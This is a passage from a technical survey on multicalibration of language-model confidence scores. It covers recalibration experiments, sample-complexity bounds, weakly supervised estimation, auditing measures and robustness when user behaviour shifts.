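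| Method | BigBench | MMLU | OpenBookQA | TruthfulQA | MathQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.324 | 0.305 | 0.261 | 0.476 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| Scaling | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.236 | 0.204 | 0.173 | 0.201 |
| Standard patching (IGHB) | 0.259 | 0.252 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.190 | 0.208 |
| Modified patching (IGLB) | 0.242 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.197 |
| Regression on the groups (GCULR) | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.235 | 0.205 | 0.173 | 0.198 |

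Recalibration helped substantially, but nearly all the improvement came from scaling. On MMLU, scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.076, and modified patching lowered it by only another 0.003. The most that modified patching added on any of the six datasets was 0.004. Standard patching did worse than scaling on all six, despite its stronger theoretical guarantee, because it overfitted the labeled answers.

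Using larger, one-sided bins mattered most among the changes that turn standard patching into modified patching. On MMLU, that change alone improved the Brier score from 0.252 to 0.227. Rescaling the confidence within each patch, without the larger bins, worsened the score to 0.260. This makes sense because answers in an ordinary bin have almost the same confidence, so rescaling mostly fits noise.

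On MathQA, no method could have gained much by using groups. Judging by the reported accuracies, about 22% of the answers were correct, and always stating 22% confidence would also give a Brier score of about 0.173. After recalibration, the scores apparently contained almost no information about which answers were right.

As in the running example, small changes in the Brier score can hide sizable errors within groups. Detommaso and colleagues also measured calibration within 16 subject areas of MMLU, this time with a language model's guesses about the topic as the groups. Averaging their squared errors over the subjects and taking the square root gives a typical error of 30 points for the raw scores, 20 for standard patching, 16.5 for scaling and 15 for modified patching.

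Modified patching beat scaling in all 16 subjects, usually by a small margin. A result that consistent is unlikely to be luck. Two of the larger differences were in security, where the typical error was 15 points with modified patching and 19 with scaling, and in social science, where it was 11 and 14. Regression on the groups did no better than scaling by this measure. It corrects each group's average, but the remaining errors were evidently at particular confidence levels. Some of the 15-point error in security may also be sampling noise, since each subject had a limited number of test answers spread across many confidence levels.

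The choice of raw score mattered more than the correction. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also tried the model's probability for its preferred option. With scaling alone, that probability had a Brier score of 0.208 on MMLU, better than P(True) with any correction. The comparison is not exact, because each scoring method also determined which option counted as the model's answer. Still, an operator with a poor raw score should probably look for a better one before adding groups.

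Manggala and colleagues found a larger benefit from grouping. They divided questions and answers into separate cells by meaning and corrected verbalized confidence within each cell. Their best method is closely related to SyRoUP. It starts with the formula

log-odds of a correct answer = B + U(s) + (C + V(s)) × confidence,

where s is the cell. As in SyRoUP, each group has its own constant and slope. But here the method pulls U(s) and V(s) toward zero when a cell has few labeled answers, so that a small cell borrows from the rest of the data. A second step then sorts the answers in each cell into bins and replaces their confidence with the average fitted value in the bin.

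They tested this on Mistral and Gemma, two families of open models. The figures below are average calibration errors within the cells on MMLU.

| Model and form of confidence | No correction | Platt scaling | Correction by cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, number | 0.639 | 0.258 | 0.149 |
| Gemma, number | 0.636 | 0.228 | 0.151 |
| Mistral, words | 0.532 | 0.249 | 0.160 |
| Gemma, words | 0.603 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

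When the researchers chose the number of cells on separate data, they never selected a single cell covering everything. This supports grouping, although the comparison favors their method. Scoring used the same cells that their method was fitted to correct, while Platt scaling did not use those cells.

Manggala and colleagues also measured the accuracy of answers above a confidence threshold, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1. For Mistral's numerical confidence, this average was 0.255 without correction, 0.126 with Platt scaling and 0.306 with correction by cell. The drop with Platt scaling is misleading, because it occurred when few rescaled scores were high enough to pass the upper thresholds. Platt scaling normally leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so a system could show the same answers as before by lowering its threshold. The shortage of high scores may also explain part of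 the difference between Platt scaling and correction by cell.

### When simple calibration is enough

The strongest evidence against the need for multicalibration comes from ordinary classifiers. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on images, text and tables of personal data. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each dataset, such as "Black women" or reviews that mention books, and examined the worst-calibrated group.

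On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall also tended to be well calibrated within the groups. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, multicalibration reduced the worst group's error by at most about 0.01 on most datasets. The exception was a dataset on mortgage applications, where the models were initially less well calibrated and multicalibration reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.07.

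The table gives examples of the worst group's error, measured with a smoothed ECE that needs no bins. *Isotonic regression* is a standard recalibration method that ignores groups. It maps each raw score to a new one using a curve that can take any rising shape, so it is more flexible than Platt scaling.

| Model and task | No correction | Isotonic regression | Standard patching |
|---|---|---|---|
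| Neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Naive Bayes is a simple classifier known for extreme probabilities, and either kind of recalibration removed most of its error. On language and image data, patching improved the worst group in five of six cases, but isotonic regression sometimes did better, as the DistilBERT row shows.

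Patching also requires setting aside labels that could otherwise be used to train the model, and for the neural network in the first row, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 83.5%. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon treat this as a serious challenge to the field, because a separate correction step isn't worth it if a practitioner can get better multicalibration by using all the data for training.

A theorem in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok and colleagues, 2023) helps explain why training alone can be enough. Its argument is related to the proof that patching stops. If a network's confidence is wrong at some confidence level on a group that a small network can recognize, adding the small network as a patch would lower the squared error. So if a large network already has the lowest possible error for its size, and making it a little larger would hardly help,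 it must be approximately multicalibrated for every group that a small network could recognize.

The theorem has limits even for ordinary classifiers. It assumes that training finds the best possible network, which real training may not do. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon point out that practitioners also can't use it to determine how complicated the groups can be for a given network. No imperfect model can be multicalibrated for every conceivable group because, as Hansen and colleagues note, one could always define a group as the cases the model gets wrong.

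The main problem with applying the theorem to language models is that it covers networks trained to predict the verdict itself. A chat model's training does not directly minimize the error in its stated confidence that its answers are correct. Platt scaling is trained on verdicts, but it uses only the raw score and not the conversation. The theorem is most likely to apply to a large separate calibrator that takes the whole conversation as input and is trained on verdicts from every kind of exchange. It might learn the effects of user behavior without being given a list of groups.

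The experiments on language models fit this explanation. In the tests by Detommaso and colleagues, a single scaling often did nearly as well as multicalibration when the groups were topics. In the experiments where users challenged the model, a single scaling left a large error. Platt scaling had an average ECE of 0.226 at the second turn, compared with 0.045 for MTCal. Topic mostly affects how hard a question is, which the raw score already partly reflects. A challenge can change the relation between the score and accuracy, which no single curve can correct. This suggests that behavior groups may be more useful than topic groups, although the two sets of experiments used different models, scores and measures.

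### Multicalibration in production

Tax and colleagues provide the best evidence that multicalibration can be worthwhile in practice. They applied MCGrad, the method based on boosted decision trees, to 27 classifiers that Meta was already using with Platt scaling. In randomized tests on live traffic, the MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of the 27 classifiers, and it replaced the existing version in those cases.

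They also compared results with and without MCGrad for 120 models on another Meta platform. Calibration error (ECE) improved for 86% of them, and the median change was a 54% reduction. Log loss, which measures overall predictive quality, improved for 89%, but the median reduction was only 1.4%. Results for 65 models in a later period were similar.

A minority of models got worse. In the later period, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth of models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and traced most to engineers' mistakes, such as drawing training and test data from different populations. MCGrad stops when its validation error rises, but this can't protect against validation data that differ from the cases the model will be used on.

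Tax and colleagues also ran MCGrad on 11 public datasets, using the same demographic groups. It reduced multicalibration error by an average of 54%, compared with 36% for standard patching and 16% for isotonic regression. These results don't directly contradict those of Hansen and colleagues. The starting model was always logistic regression, which can't represent many combinations of features and so leaves more error for MCGrad to correct. Tax and colleagues also measured the strength of the evidence for miscalibration instead of its size, so a small error in a dataset of several million people can count as a large one. On the smallest dataset, where there was little evidence of miscalibration before recalibration, MCGrad reduced the measure by only 2.8%.

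The production tests also don't show how much of the gain came from calibration within groups and how much came from better ranking. MCGrad uses the model's features, while Platt scaling uses only its score, so MCGrad can change which cases rank highest as well as how confident the model is. It improved the ranking for 24 of the 27 classifiers.

None of the 27 classifiers estimated whether a language model's answer was correct. They were boosted trees with established feature lists and a steady supply of outcomes from live use. A chat system has no ready-made features for user behavior, and it would need reliable correctness labels on enough answers for each kind of behavior.

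## How many labeled examples does the guarantee need?

Every recalibration method needs labeled answers, which take time and money to collect. The *sample complexity* of the task is the number of labels needed to bring the error for every group down to at most a target ε. A group's error here is its ECE times its share of all answers, the measure that Collina and colleagues use. The labeled answers are a random sample of the traffic, and the method must reach the target with a probability of at least two thirds, for any traffic and any list of groups up to a given size.

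Results of this kind leave out constant factors and usually logarithmic factors. The label counts below are therefore orders of magnitude, more useful for comparing goals than for deciding how many examples to label.

### Square or cube

Marginal calibration to within ε takes about 1/ε² labels, or 400 for ε = 0.05. The simplest way to achieve it is to measure the model's overall accuracy and state that number as its confidence in every answer, though this doesn't show which answers are more likely to be correct. With 400 labels, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most 2.5 points, so the measurement is within 5 points of the true accuracy about 95% of the time.

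In April 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proved that multicalibration to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ labels, or 8,000 for ε = 0.05. Roughly, a confidence accurate to 0.05 needs about 20 levels, and measuring the accuracy at each level takes about 400 labels. A system that only needs marginal calibration can avoid most of this labeling by merging levels, but merging isn't possible with a demanding list of groups. Halving ε multiplies the number of labels by four for marginal calibration and by eight for multicalibration.

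The 1/ε³ requirement applies when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, even if it grows only as a power of log(1/ε). With a fixed number k of groups, 1/ε² labels are still enough, but the constant can be very large. The k group-membership tests divide the exchanges into at most 2^k combinations, and measuring the accuracy of each combination separately takes about 2^k/ε² labels. With 12 groups and ε = 0.05, that is 4,096 × 400, or about 1.6 million labels.

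The general method in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* needs only about log(k)/ε³ labels, or 20,000 for the same 12 groups. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) lowered this to (1/ε + log k)/ε², or about 9,000. According to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026), no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors once the number of groups exceeds a certain power of log(1/ε).

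The improved formula requires about 9,000 labeled examples for 12 groups and only about 10,800 for 1,000 groups. But a list of 1,000 groups will contain many rare ones, for which this guarantee is weak.

The estimate of 1.6 million labels is often too high, because many combinations never occur. A user cannot object to the previous reply in the first turn, for example. If only 20 combinations occurred, measuring each one would take about 8,000 labels, no more than the general method needs. Four groups have at most 16 combinations, which would take 6,400. Separate measurement is therefore reasonable when there are few combinations, though it discards the raw score and gives every answer in a combination the same confidence.

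### How researchers arrived at the cube

The known upper limit on the number of labels needed fell a long way before it met the lower limit. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts the earlier results to a common measure. By that measure, the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needed about 1/ε⁷ labels, or 1.28 billion for ε = 0.05. Tiny groups account for part of this requirement. If every group has at least some fixed share of the data, the exponent falls from 7 to 5.5.

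In 2022, Gupta and colleagues reached an exponent of 4, or 160,000 labels, with a method that processes examples one at a time. In 2025, Noarov and colleagues published an algorithm of the same type that lowered the exponent to 3, and Ghuge and colleagues independently found another with the same exponent.

For many years, the only known lower bound on the number of labels was the 1/ε² needed to estimate a single average. In 2025, Gibbs and Tibshirani raised the exponent from 2 to 5/2 for *calibrated multiaccuracy*, which combines marginal calibration with multiaccuracy and is weaker than multicalibration. Their proof covered only systems that always give the same input the same confidence, so a system that picked its confidence partly at random might still have needed only 1/ε² labels. The April 2026 proof ruled this out for multicalibration.

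The exponent also depends on how the error is measured. For one measure based on squared errors, the same work proves an exponent of 1.5 instead of 3. This doesn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed, because a typical error of 0.05 is 0.0025 when squared, and 1/0.0025^1.5 is again 8,000.

### Why fewer labels are not always enough

The lower bound comes from an artificial case that makes multicalibration as hard as possible. The inputs fall into m equally common kinds, where m is about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. Accuracy never falls from one kind to the next, so its graph looks like a staircase.

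The kinds of user behavior come in pairs. The first kind in each pair has a known accuracy. The second has either the same accuracy or a slightly higher one, by an amount proportional to 1/m. A secret bit records whether it is higher. The bits of all the pairs form a codeword from a known list, in which any two codewords differ in at least an eighth of their bits. The proof has three steps.

1. *Multicalibration forces accurate prediction.* Marginal calibration does not, because errors on different kinds of input can cancel. On a rising staircase, any stated confidence is too high for the kinds below some cut-off and too low for those above it. Groups that separate the two sides stop these errors from canceling. Giving each cut-off its own group would not be enough for the proof, because every group could have a small error of its own and these might add up. The proof instead uses a small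 set of groups whose weighted combinations approximate every cut-off. The average distance between confidence and true accuracy is then at most a multiple of log m times the multicalibration error.

2. *Accurate prediction reveals the code.* Because any two codewords differ in many bits, their staircases are a clear distance apart on average. If the stated confidences are close enough to the true staircase, it is the nearest one on the list, so anyone can read off the codeword.

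3. *Revealing the code takes many samples.* The number of possible codewords grows exponentially with m, so identifying the right one takes an amount of information proportional to m. Each labeled answer supplies very little. To tell apart two accuracies that differ by 1/m takes about m² answers, so one answer supplies information on the order of 1/m². The total is therefore about m ÷ (1/m²) = m³ answers, which is 1/ε³ apart from logarithms. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links information to the chance of a wrong guess, makes this argument exact.

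This worst-case theorem shows that some combination of traffic and groups requires this many labels, but a particular chat system may need fewer. The proof also applies only to very small errors, because its constants require an ε below about 0.000004 even for the smallest staircase, which has 16 steps. So it does not establish that 12 behavior groups need 8,000 labels for an ε of 0.05.

Real behavior groups may need far fewer labels. The running example has only four kinds of exchange, so about 1,600 labels would be enough to measure each to within 5 points. MTCal, the calibrator that corrects each turn separately, brought average ECE below 0.06 at each of the first two turns with only 800 training questions. However, each question could supply several labeled answers.

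### Confidence that depends on a coin flip

The matching upper bound comes from a method that goes through the labeled answers in order. Before it sees each verdict, it builds a rule that assigns every possible input a set of probabilities over a grid of K confidence levels. For instance, a rule might give a certain input 0.60 with probability 3/4 and 0.65 with probability 1/4. After T answers, the method has T rules, and the final predictor averages them. Leaving out logarithms, its error is about

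1/K + √(K/T).

The first term is the rounding error from using only K confidence levels. The second is noise, which grows with K because with more levels, there are fewer answers at each one. With T labeled answers, setting K to T^(1/3) makes both terms T^(−1/3), so reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε³ answers.

To show a user one number, the system has to draw it at random from the averaged probabilities. Two users with identical conversations could then see different confidences for the same answer. Noarov and Roth point out that this makes the system harder to audit and its results harder to reproduce, and that it fits poorly with the idea of a trustworthy prediction.

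The remedy of flipping the coins once for each input and keeping the results can break calibration, as a simple example from Noarov and Roth shows. Suppose users ask only two questions, equally often, and the model always gets the first wrong and the second right. For the first question, the system states a confidence of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. For the second, it states 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. The system is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the answers given a confidence of 1/3 are correct, as are two thirds of those given 2/3. But if the system fixes one of these two numbers for each question, the ECE is at least 1/6, whichever numbers are chosen.

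Fixing the coin flips causes trouble when some inputs recur often. When every input is rare, the errors from many separate flips average out. Noarov and Roth therefore count how often each input occurs in the labeled data. A frequent input gets a narrow interval around its measured accuracy, and its random confidence must stay close to that interval. A rare input can receive any confidence on the grid. Fixing the coin flips then adds little error in either case, and the method still needs only about 1/ε³ labels.

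The cube does not require randomness at the time of use. Patching and boosting already produced fixed confidences, but with much worse proven rates. For a chat system, removing the randomness matters mostly for short stock questions, because few longer conversations repeat word for word.

### Weaker guarantees for fewer labels

An operator who cannot afford multicalibration can aim for calibrated multiaccuracy. It still lets errors at different confidence levels cancel within a group.

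Lu, Noarov and Roth found that this condition needs fewer labeled examples than multicalibration, with an exponent of 5/2 on 1/ε. To their surprise, reaching this rate does require randomness. If each input gets a fixed confidence, the exponent rises to 8/3, at least when the number of groups is no more than a power of 1/ε.

Random rounding reduces the number of labeled examples needed. A system with levels at every tenth can round 0.73 to 0.70 with probability 0.7 and to 0.80 with probability 0.3, instead of always rounding to 0.70. The result averages exactly 0.73, so rounding does not change the average in any group. With well-placed levels, the remaining calibration errors at neighboring levels largely cancel. The rounding error with m levels falls from about 1/m to about 1/m², so fewer levels are enough and each level has more data.

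The table compares the goals for 12 groups. The counts use natural logarithms and leave out all other constants and logarithmic factors.

| Goal | Formula | Labels for ε = 0.05 | Labels for ε = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | 1/ε² | 400 | 1,600 |
| Multiaccuracy | log(k)/ε² | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, random confidence | log(k)/ε² + 1/ε^(5/2) | 2,800 | 14,000 |
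| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed confidence | log(k)/ε² + log(k)^(1/3)/ε^(8/3) | 5,000 | 29,000 |
| Multicalibration | log(k)/ε² + 1/ε³ | 9,000 | 68,000 |
| Separate accuracy for every combination of groups | 2^k/ε² | 1.6 million | 6.6 million |

The gap between multiaccuracy and multicalibration widens as the target gets stricter, from about 9 times as many labels to about 17 times.

### Rare groups

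Suppose 2% of users want a one-word answer, and an operator wants the ECE among those answers to be at most 0.05. The definition multiplies a group's ECE by its share of users, so ε has to be 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. At that ε, 1/ε³ is a billion labels. Most of the labeling would be wasted, because the same ε would apply to the group of all answers and force their ECE down to 0.001.

Sampling the rare group on purpose is far cheaper than labeling random traffic. The system can run the group's test on unlabeled traffic, so the operator can collect matching exchanges and pay to label only those. On its own, the group needs about 400 labels for marginal calibration, or about 8,000 for multicalibration over a demanding list of subgroups. Finding 8,000 such exchanges means running the test on about 400,000, which costs almost nothing if the test is a text rule. An operator who labeled random traffic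 would need 400,000 labels to get 8,000 from this group.

Deliberately sampling a rare group overrepresents it in the labeled data. If the 2% group supplies half the labels, it counts 25 times too heavily in an average over all traffic, and it distorts the averages of groups that overlap with it. The operator can correct this by weighting each answer by its group's share of traffic divided by that group's share of the labels. The weights here are 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 inside the group and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 outside it. A sensible plan is to label a random sample for the common groups, add targeted samples for the few rare groups that matter, and weight the results.

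### Learning one verdict at a time

In the *online* setting, a system receives verdicts while it is running and can keep adjusting, which is attractive when user behavior changes. The theory does not assume that the verdicts come from a random sample, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) measures the total error over T rounds. For each group, it sums the differences between confidence and verdict at each confidence level, then adds up the absolute values of those sums. In the worst case, the largest total for any group is at least on the order of T^(2/3), and known algorithms match this apart from logarithmic factors. After 8,000 rounds, T^(2/3) is 400, an average of 0.05 per round. The number of rounds needed therefore grows with the inverse cube of the target average error, as the number of random samples does, although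 neither result implies the other.

Much of this error is due to chance. Even a forecaster who knew the true probability that each answer is correct, and always stated it rounded to one of 20 levels, would show some error. Over 8,000 rounds, each level might come up 400 times. The number of correct answers at a level would then typically differ from its expected value by on the order of √400 = 20, and the sizes of these differences would add up to about 400 over the 20 levels.

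A forecaster who needs only marginal calibration can achieve a slightly lower total calibration error by moving forecasts away from the true chance to offset earlier random errors. The best possible total for that task is between T^0.54389 and slightly less than T^(2/3). The lower-bound proofs for multicalibration use groups in which these adjustments increase the error. If group membership can depend on the stated confidence, three groups are enough for the proof: confidence well above the true chance, well below it, or close to it.

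The behavior groups considered here depend only on the prompt and answer. For such groups, the proof works only if the number of groups grows with T, to about log³ T. With a fixed list of groups, a forecaster can run a separate marginal calibration for each combination of groups, so the total grows no faster with T than in marginal calibration. As before, the total can still be up to 2^k times as large.

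### Answers with a graded score

Some graders score answers on a scale instead of marking them right or wrong. A system might then state both the expected score and the variance. When answers are marked right or wrong, the probability p that an answer is right is enough, because it fixes the variance at p(1 − p).

In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues proved in August 2026 that the guarantee takes about 1/ε^(k+2) labels for k linked properties, each of which builds on the ones before it, when the number of groups is at most a power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.05, an average and the mean absolute deviation around it would take about 160,000 labels. Mean, variance and skewness together would take about 3.2 million. The earlier rough argument extends to these cases because 20 levels for each property give 20^k combinations, and each combination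 needs about 400 labels.

Predicting fewer properties does not always help, because some, such as variance, cannot be multicalibrated alone. Suppose answers to one question always score 1, answers to another always score 2, and users ask both equally often. Scores never vary within a question, so the system must state a variance of 0 for each. But the scores for both questions together have a variance of 1/4, so 0 is wrong for the group containing all answers. If the system also states the expected score, the two questions get different predictions and the conflict disappears.

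### Learning from incomplete labels

A chat service may have millions of conversations but few reliable labels. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to estimate and correct multicalibration error when the usual labels are missing.

In one of their settings, the operator has a random sample of correct answers, a random sample of all answers without verdicts, and an estimate of overall accuracy. For any group and confidence level p, the signed error is

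(overall accuracy × share of correct answers that fall there) − (p × share of all answers that fall there).

The first product is the share of all answers that are both correct and in that group at that level. In the running example, overall accuracy is 70%, and 240 of the 700 correct answers (34.3%) followed a user's proposal, so the first product is 0.70 × 0.343 = 0.24. Proposals make up 40% of all exchanges, all with a confidence of 0.70, so the second product is 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The difference is −0.04, and dividing it by the group's share of 0.40 gives −0.10, the same 10-point gap we would find with complete labels.

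The method depends heavily on its assumptions. If the operator assumed 75% overall accuracy, the estimated gap would shrink to 5.7 points. The labeled correct answers must also be a fair sample of all correct answers, so a user's thumbs-up would be a poor substitute for a label if people tend to approve of replies that repeat their own guess.

Futami and Ishida's method doesn't even need labels on individual answers if there are two pools of answers with known and different accuracies. Suppose 80% of the answers in one pool and 50% in the other are correct. A group's frequency in each pool is a weighted average of its frequency among correct answers and its frequency among wrong ones, with weights of 80/20 in the first pool and 50/50 in the second. This gives two equations that can be solved for the two unknown frequencies. However, the pools may differ only in their proportions of correct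 and wrong answers. First turns and later turns would not qualify, because users behave differently in them.

The estimation error shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows only slowly with the number of groups and levels. With 12 groups and 20 levels, about 2,500 examples from each source would bring it to roughly 0.05, ignoring constants. This limit applies to the largest error at any single group and level, whereas ECE adds up the errors over all levels. In Futami and Ishida's experiments, estimates from incomplete labels could track those from complete ones, and recalibration with incomplete labels could improve classifiers trained on complete labels. Some examples still need careful grading, if only to find the overall accuracy.

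### Checking the result

An operator needs additional labeled answers to check whether recalibration worked. The usual binned ECE is unreliable for small groups because it counts random variation as error. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a group with 50 labeled answers, five at each of ten confidence levels from 0.05 to 0.95. Its measured ECE would still average about 0.15. With 5,000 answers, the average would fall to about 0.014. Wider bins would reduce this noise but could hide real errors.

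Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, propose a measure without bins. For each group, they take the gap and its expected random variation σ, as Tax and colleagues do. The measure is the largest value, over all groups, of

gap × (σ for everyone / σ for the group).

In the running example, the gap after a user's proposal is 0.10. Those exchanges are 40% of the data and have the same confidence as the rest, so the ratio is √0.4 and the group's score is 0.10 × √0.4 ≈ 0.063. Later turns have a gap of 0.075 and a score of 0.047. A group of only 20 answers with a gap of 0.10 would have a score of 0.014.

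A group's weight is thus proportional to the square root of its size. This is a compromise between weighting all groups equally, which lets small, noisy groups dominate, and weighting them by share, which nearly ignores small groups. When Guy and colleagues left out the weighting in tests on two benchmark datasets, the measure became noisy.

An operator who compares many recalibration methods on the same held-out answers also risks choosing one that did best partly by luck. Shabat and colleagues (2020) and Rosenberg and colleagues (2022) derived *uniform convergence* bounds, which limit the difference between measured and true error for every candidate at once. For a finite list of candidates, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* notes that these bounds do not show that any candidate has low error.

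In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues prove that no finite sample can reliably measure how far a system's confidences are from the nearest perfectly multicalibrated ones, even with two groups. In their example, three equally common inputs have accuracies of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + α. One group contains the first two inputs, the other contains the last two, and the system's confidence is always 0.5.

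If α is exactly zero, both groups have an accuracy of 0.5, so the system is perfectly multicalibrated. If α is slightly above zero, the second group must have a confidence slightly above 0.5 while the first must still have exactly 0.5, and the input they share cannot have both. The only perfectly multicalibrated confidences are then the true accuracies, which differ from the system's confidences by more than 0.3 on average. However many answers the operator labels, α could be too small to detect.

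An error of α/2 in one group hardly matters to users of such a system, and it changes the size-weighted error of the worst group only slightly. The size-weighted error is therefore a more practical measure, but it can be tiny even when the system states 0.5 for an input whose accuracy is 0.2. Derhake and colleagues show that including every overlap between groups solves this problem in principle. In the example, the overlap is the second input alone, so checking it would reveal the 30-point error. The resulting measure is feasible for a small number of groups, but with more groups, many overlaps may contain too few answers to check.

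## Does the guarantee survive when users change their behavior?

Multicalibration's guarantee applies to the traffic that supplied the labels, and users may behave differently later. In the running example, suppose a redesigned input box leads people to guess first, and the share of messages that propose an answer rises from 40% to 80%. The split between first and later turns stays the same among messages that propose an answer and among those that don't.

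| Kind of exchange | Accuracy | Old share | New share | New share ÷ old share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, no answer proposed | 80% | 40% | 13.3% | 1/3 |
| First turn, user proposes an answer | 65% | 20% | 40% | 2 |
| Later turn, no answer proposed | 70% | 20% | 6.7% | 1/3 |
| Later turn, user proposes an answer | 55% | 20% | 40% | 2 |

The assistant is as accurate as before on each kind of exchange, but its overall accuracy falls from 70% to 63.3%. A flat confidence of 0.70, which was perfectly calibrated before, is now 6.7 points too high. The group-wise confidences of 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.55 still match the accuracy in every row, and their average falls to 63.3% without any new labels.

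This only works if the groups are divided by the behavior that changes. A correction that sorts exchanges by turn alone assigns 75% confidence on first turns and 62.5% on later ones. After the change, its average confidence would be 69.2%, still 5.8 points too high.

### How the old errors carry over

The change in the example is a *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the model's chance of being correct on any given input stays the same. Let w(x) be the new frequency of input x divided by its old frequency. Any average over the new traffic then equals an average over the old traffic with each answer weighted by w(x).

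In the example, w(x) is 2 when the user proposes an answer and 1/3 otherwise, so it is a weighted sum of two groups on the list:

w(x) = 1/3 × everyone(x) + 5/3 × proposal(x).

In general, suppose w(x) = Σ c(g) × g(x), where some of the weights c(g) may be negative. For each group g and confidence level p, let b(g, p) be the average of Y − p over the group's answers at that level, multiplied by those answers' share of all the old traffic. For each group, the sum of |b(g, p)| over all levels is the group's share of the old traffic times its ECE. Multicalibration, as Collina and colleagues define it, requires this sum to be at most ε for every group.

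At level p, the signed error in the new traffic is the weighted sum of the old ones, Σ c(g) × b(g, p). Therefore

new ECE = Σₚ |Σ_g c(g) × b(g, p)| ≤ Σ_g |c(g)| × Σₚ |b(g, p)| ≤ ε × Σ_g |c(g)|.

The new error is at most the old tolerance times the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the example that sum is 2, so a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees an ECE of at most 0.02 after the change.

There may be several ways to write w(x) as a weighted sum, and the one with the smallest total gives the best bound. If proposals instead fell from 40% to 10% of messages, w(x) would be 1.5 × everyone − 1.25 × proposal, with a total of 2.75. If "no answer proposed" is also on the list, 0.25 × everyone + 1.25 × no proposal gives the same w(x) with a total of 1.5. Listing a group's opposite can therefore improve the bound, and it needs no extra test.

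The bound is weak when a rare behavior becomes common. If a group grows from 1% to 50% of the traffic, the weights add up to 50, and a tolerance of 0.01 guarantees only that the ECE is at most 0.50. This is because the definition allows larger errors within rare groups. If the ECE is at most α within every group, regardless of its size, and none of the weights are negative, the new ECE is also at most α. An operator who expects a rare behavior to spread should therefore collect enough labels to calibrate that group on its own.

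The bound also covers only the new traffic as a whole. The earlier assistant always states 0.70. It is right 80% of the time on first turns without a proposal and on later turns with one, and 60% of the time otherwise. The four kinds of exchange were equally common. If proposals rise from 50% to 80% of messages, accuracy stays at 70% overall but falls to 64% on first turns and rises to 76% on later ones. To keep each group calibrated after a change, the list needs to include overlaps such as "later turn with a proposal".

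### Universal adaptability

This connection between groups and future traffic comes from survey statistics. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) considers an analyst who has outcomes for one population and wants the average outcome in another. The usual method is *propensity scoring*. The analyst compares unlabeled samples from both populations, estimates how much more common each type of person is in the second, and reweights the labeled data accordingly. The analyst has to make a new estimate for each new population.

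Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the first population and correct it in advance for a class of possible weights. They call a predictor universally adaptable if its average over any new population is nearly as accurate as the propensity-score estimate. They prove that the extra error is at most α, the tolerance used in the correction, plus a term for how poorly the class of weights fits the actual change. Their main theorem requires only multiaccuracy, so in a chat system it would guarantee that average confidence roughly matches average accuracy, but not that confidence matches accuracy at each confidence level.

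One study tested this by using data on 20,050 adults from one US health survey to predict 15-year mortality in another. The first survey included more old people, so reusing its mortality rate gave an error of 10.1 percentage points. Propensity scoring reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary random forest to 1.1, and a random forest corrected for multiaccuracy to 0.5. The corrected forest also beat the ordinary one in 11 of 12 demographic groups. It did worse only for people over 75, with an error of 2.2 points compared with the ordinary forest's 0.5.

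A second experiment simulated changes by exaggerating the differences between an online opt-in poll and a higher-quality survey. A predictor corrected with linear functions had low error under all the changes, but one corrected with decision trees had low error only when a decision tree had also generated the change. So the class of corrections has to resemble the change that happens, even if nobody knows the exact change in advance.

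*HappyMap* (2023) extends these guarantees to prediction and uncertainty estimates for unseen populations, still under covariate shift. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends them to any change whose weights are proportional to a nonnegative function in the class, with error at most α divided by that function's average over the old data. If the function is 1 inside a single group and 0 outside it, the new traffic consists entirely of that group, and the average is the group's share of the old data. The paper also gives conditions under which multicalibration itself carries over, which require the combinations of weights and groups described above.

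In Ye and Li's simulations, corrections based on constants or linear functions helped little when the new populations had complicated shapes, while corrections based on trees helped much more. They suggest designing the correction around the expected changes when these are known, and otherwise using trees as a safer default. Even trees failed when the data lacked the features that distinguished the groups.

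### Changes that the groups cannot express

Covariate shift is a weak assumption here because x contains both the prompt and the answer, and once both are fixed, the verdict hardly varies. The verdict can still change, for example when a country elects a new president or the graders adopt a stricter standard. Almost any other change is formally a change in how often each prompt-and-answer pair occurs.

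The harder condition is that a weighted sum of groups must reproduce w(x). Let r(x) be the part of w(x) that the sum leaves out. Since Y − p is never larger than 1 in absolute value, the bound becomes

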